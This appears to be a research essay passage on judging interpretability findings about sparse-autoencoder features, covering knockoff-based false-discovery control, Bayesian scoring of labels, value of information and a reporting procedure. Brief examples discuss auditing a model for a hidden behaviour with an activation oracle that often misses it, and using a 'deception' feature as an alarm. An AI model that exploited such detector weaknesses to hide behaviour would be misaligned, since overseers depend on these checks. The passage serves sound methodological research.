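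One remedy is to choose labels on one set of data and score them on another. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on a separate 1,755. Another is to limit the share of false entries in the whole list. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method called knockoffs to 512 features of a small language model that might be related to whether a film review is positive. The method gives every feature an artificial twin with the same correlations to the other features but no connection to the reviews. It then fits a classifier to all the features and twins together and calculates, for feature j,

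Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its twin|

For a feature with no connection to the reviews, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with a large negative W is therefore an estimate of how many have a large positive W by chance. Enkhbayar set the threshold so that the estimated share of false entries was at most 10%, and 129 features passed.

Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the remaining three-quarters carry no relevant signal, because a feature can also miss the threshold if its connection is weak or if it overlaps with a stronger feature. The 10% is an average over repeated use, and it depends on the twins accurately imitating the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which fits SAE activations poorly because most activations are exactly zero. The method also tests only whether a feature is associated with the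 reviews. It could give an analyst a well-founded list of patterns, but each label would still need its own test.

### Different starting beliefs and negative results

Analysts who start with different beliefs will get different rankings, as intended, but this makes a published score hard to use. The table applies the two tests from the worked example to five starting beliefs. It also shows what happens if the label passes the contrast and then fails the search for counterexamples.

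| Belief at the start | Score if the label were certain (bits) | Belief after passing both | Score (bits) | Belief after failing the second | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 15% | 0.39 | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 47% | 1.09 | 1% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 81% | 1.24 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 94% | 0.69 | 17% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 99% | 0.24 | 46% | 0.41 |

For starting probabilities between 5% and 50%, the score for passing both tests varies by a factor of less than two, so analysts in that range would roughly agree on how much attention the finding deserves. An analyst who starts outside that range can calculate their own score from the likelihood ratio, which is 17 for the two tests together.

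The likelihood ratio also depends partly on opinion. The 50% pass rate for wrong labels assumes that half of them belong to features that respond to cue words. An analyst who thinks 90% of them do would expect 86% of wrong labels to pass the contrast, which lowers its ratio from 1.9 to 1.1. A report should therefore give the pass rate for each alternative separately.

The last two columns show that a score for surprising discoveries can also reward negative results, contrary to another objection. A refutation scores highest when people believed the label. For an analyst who was 80% confident in the label, learning that it failed scores higher than learning that it passed. A ranking that listed only successful labels would omit that refutation.

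A negative result should lower an analyst's belief less when the test often misses what it is looking for. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, an activation oracle finds nothing, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore. If the oracle detects such behaviours 41.1% of the time, the auditor's belief should fall to 13%. If it detects them 16.3% of the time, as in Szablewski and colleagues' imitators, belief should fall only to 17%, a change of 0.003 bits. An auditor who didn't know the detection rate could easily find the second result reassuring.

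### Expected results that matter for a decision

A result can be worth having even if it surprises nobody. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected payoff of the best decision someone can make after learning a result, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it. De Bie describes data mining based on such payoffs as a complementary approach that is useful when someone can specify the payoffs, but considers specifying them impractical in many cases.

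Suppose a team wants to use a feature labeled "deception" as an alarm and is 90% sure that the label is right. The team would gain 10 units from a working alarm and lose 60 from relying on a false one. Without another test, installing the alarm has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 units, so the team should install it.

Now suppose the team can first run the counterexample test, with the same 90% and 10% as before. The label has an 82% chance of passing, which would raise belief to 99%, and the team would install the alarm. If the label fails, belief falls to 50% and the team should leave the alarm out. The expected payoff with the test is

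0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 60 = 8.1 − 0.6 = 7.5

The test is therefore worth 4.5 units, although its most likely result, a pass, scores only 0.10 bits and would be near the bottom of a ranking by surprise. A strange label for a feature the team will never use might score 1.2 bits but be worth nothing to this decision.

An analyst can calculate the value of information before running a test and use it to choose which tests to run. The surprise score applies after the test and helps readers choose what to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests choosing the experiments expected to most reduce uncertainty about the explanation. That is a reasonable rule for exploratory research, where nobody can estimate the consequences of being wrong, but it gives no extra weight to an uncertainty that a safety decision depends on.

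### A procedure

As of December 2026, no published study appears to combine all of the following steps, though several recent ones carry out one or two.

1. Record expectations. Before seeing any result, the analyst writes down a probability for the claim and for each main alternative, such as "responds to cue words". Forecasts from colleagues can supply a range.

2. Fix the claim and the tests. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend interventions for which competing accounts predict different results. They give an example from research on mice, where brain activity that precedes a movement might depend on one half of the brain, on either half, or on both together. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it didn't recover before the delay ended. The two results together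 supported partly redundant halves that can restore each other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

Some projects make researchers or AI agents commit to predictions or pass marks in advance. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent must write down the result its hypothesis predicts before it generates the experiment's code. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical pass marks before the analysis and credits three of its most useful results to claims that clearly missed those marks. Because experiments on AI systems can cost a dollar and take 30 seconds, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to disclose their trial runs as well, including how many prompts and which models they tried. The analyst needs that count to correct the likelihood ratio.

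3. Measure the error rates. The analyst runs the same tests on null networks and on planted features or behaviours, including some that share the suspected flaw, such as features that respond only to cue words. Small samples leave a wide margin. If 2 of 20 wrong labels survive the counterexample test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, and belief after both tests in the worked example could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. With 20 survivors out of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 87%.

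4. Update. The analyst runs the tests on data that played no part in choosing the label and multiplies the prior odds by each likelihood ratio. If two tests share a weakness, the second ratio has to come from wrong labels that passed the first.

5. Subtract what earlier findings imply. The starting belief for the next claim should include what the analyst has already learned, as in the later version of AutoDiscovery by Agarwal and colleagues. An earlier finding should count only as far as the analyst believes it. Suppose a second label is 90% likely if the first is right and 10% likely if it is wrong. While the first stood at 20%, the second deserved 26%. Now that the first has reached 81%, the second deserves 75%, and it would be a mistake to treat the first as settled and give it 90%. If the second label then passes a test with a ratio of 9, it scores 0.25 bits instead of the 0.79 it would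 have scored without the first finding.

6. Report the score under several starting beliefs. The report should also include the likelihood ratio of each test, the number of labels and tests tried, the failures, and the alternatives that the tests couldn't separate. If the labels differ much in length, the analyst can divide the score by description length, as in the original method. The pattern in the activations keeps its separate entry, scored by its ordinary information content.
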